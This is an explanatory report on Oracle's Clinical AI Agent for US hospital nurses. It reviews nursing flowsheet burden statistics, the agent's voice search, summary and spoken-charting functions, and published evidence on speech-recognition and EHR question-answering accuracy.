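# Oracle's clinical AI agent for US nurses

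## How hospital nurses keep records

Oracle's Clinical AI Agent is an AI assistant inside an electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital uses to keep and work with its patients' records. Oracle offered it first to doctors and then, on 14 September 2026, to nurses in the United States, who can now search a patient's record by voice and have the software draft summaries of the patient's care. Oracle entered the EHR business in 2022 by acquiring Cerner, then the country's second-largest EHR company after Epic, for $28.3 billion, according to McKay in *Oracle Unveils AI-Powered Clinical Assistant to Enhance Patient Care*. Cerner's main hospital system, Cerner Millennium, is now called Oracle Health Foundation.

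These assistants combine speech recognition, which turns speech into text, with a large language model. This is an AI model trained on a great deal of text, and it can interpret requests and write replies. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out steps as well as answer questions. For example, when a nurse asks for a patient's last potassium result, it can query the record and open the right screen. How useful this is to nurses depends on what they read and write in the record, which differs a good deal from what doctors read and write there.

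### Charts and flowsheets

A patient's record in the EHR is called the chart. It holds doctors' notes and orders, laboratory results, a log of medicines, and nurses' entries, many of which go into flowsheets. A flowsheet looks much like a spreadsheet. *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Jacques, Will and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout in which each column is for a date and time, each row is for one thing to record, and each cell takes either a choice from a list or typed text. For example, the heart rate row might show 92 at eight o'clock, 88 at noon and 90 at four.

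A heart rate of 88 entered in its own field is discrete data. Software can plot it, compare it with yesterday's value or raise an alert when it passes a limit. A typed remark that the patient's pulse settles when her daughter visits is free text. Software cannot plot the remark, though the next nurse may learn more from it.

Each discrete entry holds very little information. In PhysioNet's *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo 2.0*, a public sample of anonymous intensive care records, one patient's airway secretions are described in two entries for the same minute, one "minimal" and the other "thin". Each entry also includes the time of the observation and the time it was typed in. In another patient's record, a nurse entered generalized swelling 28 minutes after observing it.

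Defined fields can also be ambiguous. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, point out that some US health systems have nurses chart only abnormal findings, while others want explicit confirmation that every finding is "within defined limits". Where nurses chart only exceptions, an empty row for breath sounds suggests that the lungs sounded normal. Where they must confirm every row, an empty one may mean that the nurse had no time to listen, or listened but had no time to chart it. Software that reads the chart must account for which rule applies, and this can differ between two hospitals that use the same vendor's EHR.

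The layout also causes problems. Hospitals add rows more readily than they remove them, so the same observation can appear in several places, and some rows stay hidden until another answer opens them. When busy nurses cannot see the right row, they type a comment instead. Comments beside vital signs are common enough that Yin, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied them as a separate burden in *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation*. Rossetti and colleagues warn against discounting comments for being short, since a few words may give clinical information that the number does not.

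They also argue that the pattern of charting can show that a nurse is worried, for example through unusually frequent checks, entries at odd hours or notes in optional fields. In the group's earlier research, such signs predicted a patient's decline up to 48 hours before the physiological measurements changed. A tool that alters when and how nurses make entries could disturb that signal, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

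### A twelve-hour shift

A day shift on a hospital ward commonly runs from seven in the morning to seven in the evening. A nurse with five patients on a surgical ward, for example, starts by reading their charts to see who had an operation yesterday, what the doctors ordered overnight, which laboratory results came back, and which medicines are due at nine. At the handoff, the night nurse then passes on responsibility for the patients, going through them one at a time and adding what the charts may lack, such as that a patient's husband wants a call before any procedure. Many nurses write all this on a sheet of paper that they keep in a pocket for the rest of the day.

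Nurses start entering records on their first round of the rooms, usually beginning with vital signs: temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and often a pain score. Where a monitor feeds the EHR directly, the numbers reach the chart without typing. Elsewhere, the nurse has to take them to a computer and type them in. Skyttberg, Chen and Koch (2018), in *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, followed 200 sets of measurements in Swedish emergency care and found a delay of 7.7 minutes when staff entered the values by hand, compared with 0.6 minutes with automatic transfer.

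Next she examines each patient from head to toe, checking alertness, breath sounds, heart rhythm, abdomen, skin, wounds, drains and intravenous lines. Nurses differ on how long this takes to chart. In focus groups that Jacques and colleagues ran, one participant said the shift assessment takes the most time. Another usually finished the baseline charting in five minutes.

Nurses record medicines through a separate routine. The nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the package, the software compares both with the doctor's order, and the dose and time go into the medication administration record. Deciding to withhold a dose is also part of care. Rossetti and colleagues describe a nurse who withholds a blood pressure medicine because that morning's readings were unstable.

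Nurses keep a running total of each patient's fluids, usually in millilitres. Drinks and drips count as intake, and urine and drainage count as output, so a glass of water becomes an entry like the intake of 120 in the PhysioNet sample. Nurses also record scheduled checks. HealthTrust's *ICU/PCU Documentation Requirements (EBCD 2018.2)* (2018), a list for intensive care and step-down nurses, required a full assessment every shift, along with separate entries on sepsis, skin, falls and suicide risk. It also required a heart monitor entry every four hours and an entry every two hours for a patient in restraints.

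Little of this happens in a neat order. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* (Xia, Lew and colleagues, 2026) analysed the EHR's audit logs, which record the time of every user action, for 432 nurses at a large St. Louis hospital in 2022. In a typical shift, a nurse opened six charts and switched between patients 61 times. Emergencies delay recording further. Rossetti and colleagues note that if one patient's heart stops a minute after a nurse has treated another, she may spend the next hour or more in the first patient's room, and nothing in the other patient's chart will explain the gap. *Nurses' Time Allocation and Multitasking of Nursing Activities* (2018), an observational study of day shifts, found that nurses did most of their charting and reading at the nursing station, away from the bedside.

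At seven in the evening, the nurse hands her patients off to the next shift. She must still finish any incomplete entries. Kelum Fecht, a nurse by training, says in Commure's *Why Nursing Needs Its Own Approach to Ambient AI* (2026) that this often takes another 30 minutes to an hour. Fecht sells software meant to reduce that work and offers no data for the estimate.

Doctors on the same ward typically write an admission note, a daily progress note and a discharge summary for each patient, all in connected prose that sets out a judgement and a plan. Nurses also write some prose, but most of their record consists of individual values, each tied to a specific minute. A program that drafts a doctor's note has to produce one good text, while a program that charts for a nurse has to put many separate values in the right rows, at the right times, for the right patient.

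### How much nurses record

*Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (Collins, Couture and colleagues, 2018) found that nurses made an average of 631 to 875 manual flowsheet entries per 12-hour shift in acute care and 633 to 689 in intensive care. The counts excluded values sent by devices. The acute care range is the most commonly cited figure. Tandem Health's *Where nursing documentation time goes and why it matters for AI*, a vendor's article, credits it to a study by Jacques and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, but that study only cites the number.

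That averages one entry every 0.82 to 1.14 minutes over the shift. The volume was this high even though only a minimum set of fields was mandatory, and devices automatically supplied only 5 to 20% of all flowsheet entries. The number of entries cannot be converted directly into time, because an entry may require anything from a single click to a careful look at a wound.

Vendors such as Commure also repeat that flowsheets take up 31% of a 12-hour shift. This number does come from NYU Langone. Jacques and colleagues took the EHR vendor's activity data for February 2023, which track clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and mouse movements, and averaged them over all inpatient nurses. They report that "average EHR time spent in flowsheets was 31.11% per 12-hour shift". That could mean 31% of the shift or 31% of the time nurses spent in the EHR during a shift.

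The gap between the two readings is large, because 31% of twelve hours is 224 minutes. Logs from other hospitals come nowhere near that:

- Adrian (2021), in *Project Joy at UCHealth in Colorado*, reports 83 minutes in flowsheets per shift in January 2018 at the system's four largest older hospitals.
- Lindsay and Lytle (2022), in *Implementing Best Practices to Redesign Workflow and Optimize Nursing Documentation*, found about 90 minutes on an intensive care unit at Duke University's main hospital and 75 on a step-down unit. Nurses on those units spent 169 and 202 minutes in the EHR altogether.

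At Duke, flowsheets took roughly 53% and 37% of EHR time, but only 10 to 12% of the shift. The NYU figure fits these results far better as a share of EHR time than as a share of the shift. If that is right, the vendors' version overstates the time in flowsheets by a factor of about three or more. The mistake would be easy to make, because the paper's abstract omits the words "average EHR".

Total time in the EHR is also hard to measure because logs treat pauses differently. Across Duke's health system, nurses averaged 157 minutes per shift in early 2019 and 162 a year later, about 22% of the shift, according to a tool that treats 30 seconds without activity as a break. Xia and colleagues found 260 minutes, or 34% of the shift, but they counted any gap of up to five minutes as time in the EHR. Some of the difference between the hospitals may be real, but if a nurse turns to the patient for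 two minutes between clicks, Xia's method counts that time as EHR use and Duke's does not.

Estimates from observers and from nurses themselves differ from those in EHR logs. Observers recorded 900 hours of nursing activity at UPMC, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, and found that nurses spent 11.5% of that time documenting in the EHR and 9.1% reviewing it. The 1,095 nurses who answered Duke's survey estimated that documentation took 43% of their shift on average, with individual answers from 0 to 100%. In the NYU focus groups, estimates ranged from 10 to 50%. Logs miss paper notes and the thinking before an entry, while nurses may overestimate the time they spend on work they resent. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, cautions against claiming that nurses everywhere spend one fixed share of the shift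 on records. That seems right, and the logs from Duke and St. Louis hardly support anything more precise than a fifth to a third of the shift in the EHR.

Nurses spend much of that time reading. In the St. Louis logs, about 70% of a typical nurse's actions were information review, such as opening a report or viewing a flowsheet, and only 6% were documentation. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts actions, and one click to accept a flowsheet may file many values. UPMC's observers, who tracked activity over whole shifts, found a much smaller gap between reading and writing. Even by their figures, a tool that only sped up data entry would not speed up close to half of the EHR work.

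Duke, UCHealth and the St. Louis hospital all use Epic's software. Jacques and colleagues cite Epic's documentation to explain how their time data work. Nurses who use Oracle's EHR may spend more or less time keeping records than nurses at these hospitals.

Hospitals also have cheaper ways than AI to reduce charting time. UCHealth removed 496 flowsheet rows, and time in flowsheets fell from 83 to 65 minutes per shift by January 2020. NYU Langone encouraged nurses to set up macros, which fill many fields with one click. *Improving Nurse Documentation Time via an Electronic Health Record Documentation Efficiency Tool* (2025) links their use to less flowsheet time on medical-surgical, critical care and obstetric units, but found no significant link in emergency or rehabilitation units. Johns Hopkins Hospital now lets nurses mark a reassessment as unchanged instead of filling in every row, and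 a hospital leader quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *171K+ clicks saved* says this saves 13 minutes per reassessment. That figure is hard to reconcile with findings from Duke, where Lindsay and Lytle filmed four nurses doing the same task before a similar change and all took less than seven minutes.

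## What Oracle released in September 2026

On 14 September 2026 Oracle Health, the division that sells Oracle's EHR, announced that the Clinical AI Agent was available for nurses in the United States. Targeted News Service carried the opening of the press release, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Helps Nurses Alleviate Documentation Burden and Streamline Care*. Oracle lists three functions in the subtitle: "voice-forward chart navigation, AI-powered acute nursing summaries, and voice-enabled discrete charting".

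In voice-enabled discrete charting, or spoken charting, the nurse says a value aloud, such as a pulse of 88, and the software enters it in the right field. "Acute" here means hospital care, as opposed to clinic visits.

Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health and life sciences business, presented the release as a response to nurses' workload. "Too much of their day is spent on manual repetitive work," Verma said (quoted in Hughes, 2026, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*). Verma's examples were searching for information, documenting care and coordinating with colleagues. These match the agent's functions fairly well if the summaries count as help with coordination.

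### Where nurses can use it

The nurse version runs in Oracle Health Foundation, the former Cerner system, and is for inpatient units, where patients stay overnight (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*). It is unclear whether that includes emergency departments. Pennic mentions only inpatient care for nurses, and Oracle listed emergency departments separately from inpatient care when it extended a function for doctors to hospitals in March 2026.

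Hospitals can now buy these functions. A nurse can use them only after her employer has bought them and switched them on.

Oracle also sells a newer EHR, which is easy to confuse with Oracle Health Foundation. Oracle released this "all-new" system in August 2025 for ambulatory care (clinics and practices where patients don't stay overnight) and planned to add hospital functions later. Doctors can ask it aloud for recent laboratory results or current medicines, much as nurses now can in Oracle Health Foundation. A month after the launch, Dunivan (2025), writing for the consultancy Advisory Board, told nurses that the new EHR would change their routines and that "ambient nursing tools" for inpatient charting were coming soon.

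A year later, the nurse functions arrived in the older system. This is probably better for hospitals that already use that system, since they can get the functions without replacing their EHR. The functions also differ from the ambient capture Dunivan described, in which software listens to ordinary talk at the bedside and drafts documentation from it. In Pennic's account, the nurse instead deliberately dictates to the software.

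Most American hospitals cannot use the nurse version, because they run another company's EHR. KLAS Research, a firm that tracks health software, put Oracle's share of the acute care hospital market at 22.9% after 2024 and Epic's at 42.3%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health debuts AI-powered EHR designed as a 'voice-first' solution*. Oracle lost a net 74 hospitals in 2024, so its share may be lower now.

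The September release of the nurse version covers only the United States, but Oracle may later expand it to other countries, as it did with the doctors' version. It brought that version to Canada in May 2025 and made its note drafting generally available in the United Kingdom in February 2026.

### Whether spoken charting is available

Accounts of the release differ on spoken charting. Hughes writes that nurses can navigate charts by voice and generate summaries, but doesn't mention spoken charting. Pennic describes all three functions as part of the product that went on sale that day.

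Of the three features, only spoken charting deals with the several hundred values that a hospital nurse enters by hand in a shift. Search and summaries mainly help nurses read the chart, so they would not reduce typing.

Oracle's own wording supports Pennic. Its product page describes nine functions with the phrase "is planned to", including tracking which patients are ready for discharge and drafting requests for insurers' approval, but uses the present tense for nurses, who can "use voice to capture charting details". A linked item on the page also describes nurses capturing discrete data in near real time. Oracle warns in a footnote about its future plans that some features are not yet on sale in the United States, but the nurse function has no footnote mark.

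The page is undated and uses a product name Oracle adopted for its agents around the time of the release or later, so it is better evidence for the end of 2026 than for 14 September. But the release's subtitle, Pennic's article and the product page all agree, so spoken charting most likely went on sale with the other two functions. Hughes probably shortened the list.

Pennic also says nurses can enter information such as observations, vital signs, fluid measurements and assessments this way. Pennic does not list medicines, but does mention the medication administration record as one of the structured records nurses keep. The omission may be deliberate, since a spoken entry alone would not provide the safety check that barcode scanning does.

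### From digital assistant to AI agent

Oracle built the product for doctors and added nurses three years after first announcing it. In September 2023, around the time of its annual health conference, the company presented a Clinical Digital Assistant, with a disclaimer that the announcement was "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Suhas Uliyar, then a senior vice president at Oracle Health, spoke of bringing generative AI and "voice-first capabilities" to the company's EHRs, according to Healthcare IT News' *Oracle Cerner adds generative AI to its EHR platforms*. The same article reports that Oracle had recently lost two major American clients and that others were worried about its plans, so the company had a commercial reason to hurry.

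The assistant reached ambulatory clinics in June 2024. In Healthcare IT News' *Oracle's new Clinical Digital Assistant offers genAI for ambulatory clinics*, Ryan McFarland, a family doctor in Wisconsin, describes talking to patients while the system captures "all the details, notes and next-step actions" in the background. The doctors' version still relies on this ambient capture.

On 29 October 2024 Oracle renamed the product the Clinical AI Agent and called it the second generation. Hughes and Pennic both put the doctors' launch about two years before the nurse version, which fits the renamed product better than the original one. Oracle then expanded it in several steps:

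- In March 2025 Oracle reported that the agent covered more than 30 medical specialties. By the Canadian launch in May, it covered more than 40.
- On 2 February 2026 Oracle added drafted orders. The software listens to an appointment and prepares orders for tests, scans and prescriptions.
- On 11 March 2026 Oracle extended note drafting to inpatient and emergency care, where one note may have to cover several conversations and events.
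- On 19 August 2026 Oracle added dictation, help with reviewing charts, and automated coding, which produces the codes that doctors use to bill for clinic visits.
- On 14 September 2026 Oracle released the nurse version.

Hospital doctors in the United States had been able to buy the agent's inpatient note-drafting function for only six months when the nurse version came out. Oracle's March announcement of that function contradicts Pennic, who writes that the agent had drafted inpatient notes since its launch nearly two years earlier. Much of the product's track record, including the 400,000 hours that Oracle says it has saved doctors, therefore probably comes from clinics. That experience is a weak guide to how the nurse version will perform, because charting on a ward is very different from writing a note about a clinic visit.

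The nurse version may be more closely related to the chart review function, which Oracle released for doctors less than four weeks earlier. Both search a patient's record for relevant information. They may share software, though Oracle does not describe how they are related.

Oracle has since changed the name again. Its product page and December announcements use "Oracle Health AI Agents", which also covers software for billing and for patients, such as help with booking appointments. A hospital that has bought Oracle Health AI Agents may therefore not have any of the software for nurses.

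### How far it acts on its own

In the software industry, "agent" often means a program that works through a long task with little supervision. Hughes writes that Oracle's agent "works autonomously" for doctors, drafting notes, proposing follow-up tests and generating discharge summaries. It doesn't need a separate request for each draft. However, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, it prepares orders "for physician review and approval".

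The nurse version does less unprompted. The table compares the main functions for doctors and nurses.

| Function | What starts it | What a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's note | Conversation with the patient | The text, which Oracle calls a draft |
| Doctor's orders | Conversation with the patient | Each order, according to Becker's Hospital Review |
| Billing codes | The visit's conversation and documentation | The codes, which Oracle calls suggestions |
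| Chart search for nurses | A spoken request | Nothing, since a search does not change the chart |
| Nursing summary | Apparently a request from the nurse | Pennic mentions no approval step |
| Spoken charting | The nurse dictating a value | Pennic mentions no approval step |

The entry for summaries is uncertain. Hughes writes that nurses can "generate" them, which suggests that a nurse has to ask for them. Neither Hughes nor Pennic describes summaries that appear automatically, though a hospital could also want one ready for every patient at seven in the evening.

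Pennic describes software that turns the nurse's spoken words into values in the record in near real time. Such software commonly lets the user review and correct the values before filing them, and Oracle's may well do the same. Without that step, values would enter the chart without the nurse checking them. A nurse who gets the wrong laboratory result from a search may notice and ask again, but a wrong pulse in a flowsheet can set off an alert or mislead a doctor who was not in the room.

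The original name, "assistant", describes the nurse version better than "agent". It is an agent in the limited sense that it carries out steps, such as finding a record or filling in a field, but a nurse seems to start each one. Oracle plans a function that would go further by tracking whether patients are ready to go home and prompting the care team when an early discharge looks possible. To do this, the software would have to monitor charts continuously and determine when to interrupt someone.

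### Hospitals that have tried or planned to use it

AtlantiCare, a health system in New Jersey, expected spoken charting before its nurses had Oracle's software. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AtlantiCare cuts documentation time by 50% with Oracle AI*, an AtlantiCare representative named Ruch lists conversational search, chart summarization, shift summaries and "voice-based discrete charting" as features for nurses. Oracle later announced a similar set of features, apparently with the two kinds of summary combined into one.

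AtlantiCare was also installing bedside monitors that send vital signs straight to the EHR, and it planned to let nurses document on a mobile device instead of wheeling a computer into the room. Both changes could save time without any AI. If AtlantiCare's nurses later spend less time charting, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to Oracle's agent unless the hospital introduces the changes separately or compares units that have different combinations of them.

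BayCare Health System in Florida is among the early adopters, according to Pennic, and is evaluating the software on working inpatient units. It hopes to reduce overtime charting after shifts and "pajama time", the record-keeping that clinicians do at home in the evening. Pennic presents BayCare as an example of early feedback showing relief from unfinished paperwork, but reports only what BayCare hopes to achieve, and the evaluation has yet to produce results. Pennic's article is also the source for BayCare being an early user, and it is wrong about when inpatient notes became available, so confirmation from BayCare or Oracle would be useful.

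On 3 December 2026 Oracle announced that Kern Medical was expanding its use of the company's software. Kern is a 222-bed public hospital in Bakersfield, California, that also runs 41 clinics. Oracle says the hospital has "already begun implementing" Oracle Health AI Agents in phases, including functions for notes, coding, dictation, billing and "nursing workflows".

That wording does not make clear whether any nurse at Kern uses the software yet. Implementation usually includes configuring and testing the system and training staff, which can take months before anyone uses it with patients. Oracle also does not specify which nursing functions Kern is installing. Kern signed the agreement in July 2026, two months before the nurse version went on sale, so it cannot have based the purchase on other hospitals' experience with the released product. Kern's interim co-chief information officer, Sandra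 Bakich, cited Oracle's "technology roadmap" as a reason for the choice, which suggests that Kern bought the software partly because of what Oracle planned to build.

The customer examples on Oracle's product page are mostly about doctors. Randy Thompson of One Sky Health praises the agent for reducing physicians' documentation. Oracle also says the agent improved satisfaction with the EHR among "providers" at Beacon Health System. In American health care, that word usually means doctors and others who diagnose and prescribe, such as nurse practitioners, but not ward nurses.

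### What Oracle has not disclosed

Oracle's product page does not identify the language models behind the agent. In 2024 the company described it as built entirely on "the world's latest generative AI technology", which could refer to almost any recent model. Hospitals and researchers need to know the model because different models make different mistakes, and a new version can perform better on one task and worse on another. Oracle also says the "nature and extent of AI assistance may evolve over time". A hospital that tests the software in January may be using something different by June, and would have to test it again to know whether the earlier results still hold.

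The page gives no error rates either. The nurse version would need more than one, because its functions can fail in different ways. A search can miss a result in the chart. A summary can leave out something important or state something the record does not support, and spoken charting can put the right number in the wrong row or under the wrong time. In February 2026, Oracle called the orders its software drafts for doctors "highly accurate", but drafting an order from a conversation is a different task from any of these.

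Oracle promises "interpretable, explainable AI outputs" so that users understand the basis for recommendations, but does not specify on the page what this means for a nursing summary. It could mean a link from each sentence to the chart entry behind it, which a nurse could check in seconds, or a general explanation of how the software works, which would be of little use at a handoff.

The page lists no price. Software companies often negotiate prices with each hospital, but the lack of a public price makes the agent hard to compare with cheaper changes, such as having a hospital's own staff remove unnecessary flowsheet rows, as UCHealth did. A hospital would want to know how much more time the agent saves and at what cost.

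Oracle also doesn't say how many hospitals or nurses use the nurse version. Since the release, Oracle has linked one organisation to it, Kern, which is at an early stage of installation, and Pennic has linked another, BayCare, which is still evaluating it. Neither Kern nor BayCare has reported how many nurses use the software or how often they return to it after the first few shifts.

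## Finding things in the chart by voice

Nurses spend much of their EHR time reading, so a faster way to find information could help them. According to Pennic, nurses can ask the agent aloud, hands-free during care, for a specific diagnostic value, a patient's past operations or the current care plan. A nurse holding a dressing in place could check a lab result without taking off her gloves and walking to a computer.

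A spoken request can be for navigation, which opens a page ("open the care plan"), or for search, which answers a question ("when did she last have morphine?"). If the software opens the medication list instead of the care plan, the nurse sees the mistake at once and tries again. A search error is harder to notice, because a reply that gives the time of the wrong dose looks just like a correct one.

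Oracle uses the term "chart navigation" in its announcement and "conversational search" on its product page. Pennic's examples include specific values, so the nurse version probably does more than open pages. It is unclear whether the screen then shows the chart's own table of results or a sentence written by the language model. A nurse can check the table far more easily.

### From a spoken request to a result

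In this invented example, a nurse has a patient's chart open and says "show me the last three potassium results". Potassium affects the heart's rhythm, and nurses often check it before giving certain medicines. Oracle has not published how its software handles such a request, but systems of this type generally work as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. It combines the sound with what people are likely to say, so an unclear word just before "results" will probably come out as the name of a test.
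2. A language model identifies what the nurse wants, which here is laboratory results for potassium.
3. The software selects the patient. The nurse named nobody, so it uses the open chart.
4. It sets the time span. "The last three" is a count and needs no dates. "Since yesterday" is harder, because it could mean since midnight or since the start of yesterday's shift.
5. It matches "potassium" to entries in the hospital's database. These may include potassium in blood, potassium in urine and potassium tablets.
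6. It retrieves the matching results.
7. It displays them, for example 3.9 on Monday, 3.6 on Tuesday and 3.2 this morning.

The fifth step can go wrong even if the software transcribes every word correctly. In intensive care, the newest potassium value often comes from a blood gas machine near the bedside, and the database may list it separately from the main laboratory's results. If the software searches only the laboratory's list, "the last three" will leave out the newest value.

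*FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) compares two methods for the sixth step. In the first, the language model writes a database query and the database returns the answer. For example, to find a patient's last blood test of a certain type this year, the query filters by test type and date, sorts the results and takes the last one. In the second, the model reads the patient's records and writes the answer itself.

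The query method needs much less computing. OpenAI's o4-mini model processed an average of 1,609 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question when it used queries, compared with 629,829 when it read the records. Queries also make it harder for the model to invent a number, because the value comes straight from the database. But a query for the wrong test or dates will return a real value that doesn't answer the question.

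### What Oracle says about its method

Oracle has said more about how it matches words to medical concepts than about the rest of its voice search. At a company conference in September 2025, Seema Verma described the Oracle Knowledge Graph, which links diagnoses, laboratory tests, medicines, procedures and insurers' rules. In Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare*, Verma says the graph lets Oracle's AI tools treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same thing. If a nurse says "heart attack" and the doctor wrote "myocardial infarction", a plain text search would miss the doctor's note.

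The nurse version may not use this graph, because Verma was describing the database under Oracle's new EHR and the nurse version runs in the older Cerner system. In August 2026 Oracle said that its clinical agents "use semantic reasoning to understand clinical meaning", which suggests a similar approach but is too vague to confirm it. Payne (2025), in *Oracle adds Agentic AI to EHRs*, reports that Oracle trained its system on clinical concepts such as conditions, laboratory results and medicines, but this was also about the new EHR.

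Besides linking synonyms, the software must determine whether a heart attack mentioned in the chart was the patient's own or her father's, and whether it happened last week or in 2009.

Oracle's chief health officer, Bharat Sutariya, told Healthcare Dive that the new EHR clearly identifies AI-generated content and outlines each AI function's data sources, intended use, limitations and risks. Similar labels in the nurse version would help nurses tell a sentence the model wrote from a value copied from the chart.

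### When the software mishears a request

Suppose a nurse asks when her patient last had hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and the software transcribes it as "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. If the patient takes both, the nurse gets the time of his last hydroxyzine dose instead. If he has never had hydroxyzine, the software finds no doses, and she may conclude that a colleague forgot to give him hydralazine.

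If nurses can ask about any patient on the ward, the software could mishear a name and return the wrong patient's result. A nurse who asked about Mr. Burns and got Mr. Barnes's potassium might not notice, because both results may be believable. Software that searches only the open chart avoids this problem, but the nurse must have the right chart open. Nurses switch charts so often that they could easily ask about one patient while another's chart is on the screen.

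A misheard date can be even harder to notice. If a nurse asks for temperatures since Sunday and the software hears "since Monday", the list will look complete but leave out any fever recorded on Sunday.

A simple safeguard is to show the request as the software understood it, such as "Maria Ortiz, blood potassium, last three", next to the answer. This works only if the nurse looks at the screen, so it would help less if the software read answers aloud. Other people in the room could also hear those answers.

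### How often speech recognition makes mistakes

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Published rates for medical speech vary widely, and none of the studies below tested Oracle's software.

The study closest to nurses' work took place in patients' homes. Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, tested Amazon's general transcription service on about 4,000 stretches of speech. The word error rate was 26% for recordings of clinicians' visits and 19% for phone calls with research staff. For stretches of four to eight words, the error rate was 39%.

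The last figure comes from recordings of ordinary conversation, in which short remarks are often mumbled or cut off. A nurse who speaks the seven-word potassium request deliberately into a device will probably get better results, especially if the software expects medical terms. Short requests still have a disadvantage, because the software has few other words to help it identify an unclear one.

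Drug names are harder to transcribe than ordinary words. In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) tested small, freely available models on 543 recordings of accented English that contained real drug names. Two general-purpose models had word error rates of 22 to 23% overall, but about 31% on medical terms. A third model, trained on doctors' dictation, had an error rate of only 19% on medical terms, but its overall error rate rose to 43% on mock conversations between doctors and patients.

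Behling counts a drug name as wrong if any part of it is wrong. Confusing insulin glargine with insulin lispro counts as a complete miss, even though the software got "insulin" right. This is sensible, since glargine is long-acting and lispro acts within minutes. Behling's list of terms has no dedicated laboratory vocabulary, though, so the results are weak evidence of how well software recognises the names of tests.

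Larger commercial systems are likely to do better than Behling's small models, but they have had similar weaknesses. The scoping review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* describes evaluations in which systems almost never transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a common heart medicine, correctly. Google's and Amazon's systems also got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. Software with this weakness might misinterpret a nurse who answers "uh-uh" when asked to confirm a patient's name. The review also found higher error rates for Black speakers, so a hospital should test the software with its own staff before relying on an average error rate.

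Hospital wards are noisy too, and a small rise in the word error rate can lead to many more serious errors in the record. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated consultations and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured record. Mild steady background noise raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of records with a high-risk error doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. Another AI model judged the errors by comparing each record with a reference that doctors had checked.

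The word error rate did not reflect this because it counts every word equally. In one of Jiang's examples, "the last two hours" became "the last two days", which is one wrong word. In another, the software dropped "don't", so a patient who had denied having a rash seemed to report one. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label the clinical impact of transcription errors for the same reason. Jiang's team tested the drafting of records, not chart search, but a request for "the last two hours" could be transcribed wrongly in the same way.

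Other people's speech caused the most errors in Jiang's tests. At the loudest level, it raised the word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for steady noise. In one case, the transcript included the sentence "I take Metformin", which the patient had not said.

In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) tested six speech-to-text systems on German emergency dialogues spoken by synthetic voices. Background talking made the results hardly any worse than road traffic did. The noise of a crowded public space added about 8 percentage points to the word error rate and caused errors such as "intranasal" for "intravenous".

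The two studies may disagree because Moser's team used the blurred chatter of a crowd, while some of the speech in Jiang's recordings was clear enough for the software to transcribe. If so, a television or a conversation at the next bed could be a bigger problem than the general hum of the ward. In Moser's tests, accuracy held up fairly well until the noise was nearly as loud as the speaker, so there is good reason to hold the microphone close.

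### How well language models answer questions from charts

Even with a perfect transcript, the software still has to find the right information. Language models do this well when the answer is a single fact. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), researchers at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the hospital's record system. The model consistently chose the right tools for retrieving data, and its accuracy was nearly perfect on all but two tasks. Long, repetitive data risked exceeding the amount of text the model could take in at once. Flowsheets are long and repetitive, so this could matter more for nurses than for doctors.

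In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly. But in 38 cases (only about 2%), it gave one right and one wrong answer to two versions of the same question, so a nurse's wording can change the answer.

Models are less accurate when they have to combine several pieces of information. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations based on real American hospital records. On average, the models met 82.6% of the scoring criteria when they had to look up one fact and 47.5% when they had to gather information from several sources. The second figure probably understates how well models search charts, because some of those tasks also required questioning a simulated patient, which was difficult for all the models.

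Du's team also measured how natural phrasing affected scores. After a potassium result, a nurse might just say "and the magnesium?" Requests that left out the verb like this scored 2.2 points lower on average than fully worded versions. Vaguer phrases such as "given all this", which refer to everything said so far, lowered scores by 5.3 points. Some models also failed to search the record at all. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes skipped a search in English that it had done correctly when the same request was in Chinese.

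The most common error in longer answers is omission. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, using the notes of patients at Stanford Health Care. A typical answer contained five facts. The best combination of model and search method found 78% of the facts, and the worst found 28%. Fabrication was rare. In a sample of answers, the patient's records supported 99.2% of what the models wrote.

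These scores somewhat understate what the models can do, because clinicians can reasonably differ on what a complete answer includes. Cahoon's team found that comparing each answer with a single reference lowered the scores. Newer models may also do better. But the task is hard for any model, since a patient in the study typically had 400 notes. For 63 of the questions, the oldest relevant fact was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record, which is more text than most novels contain.

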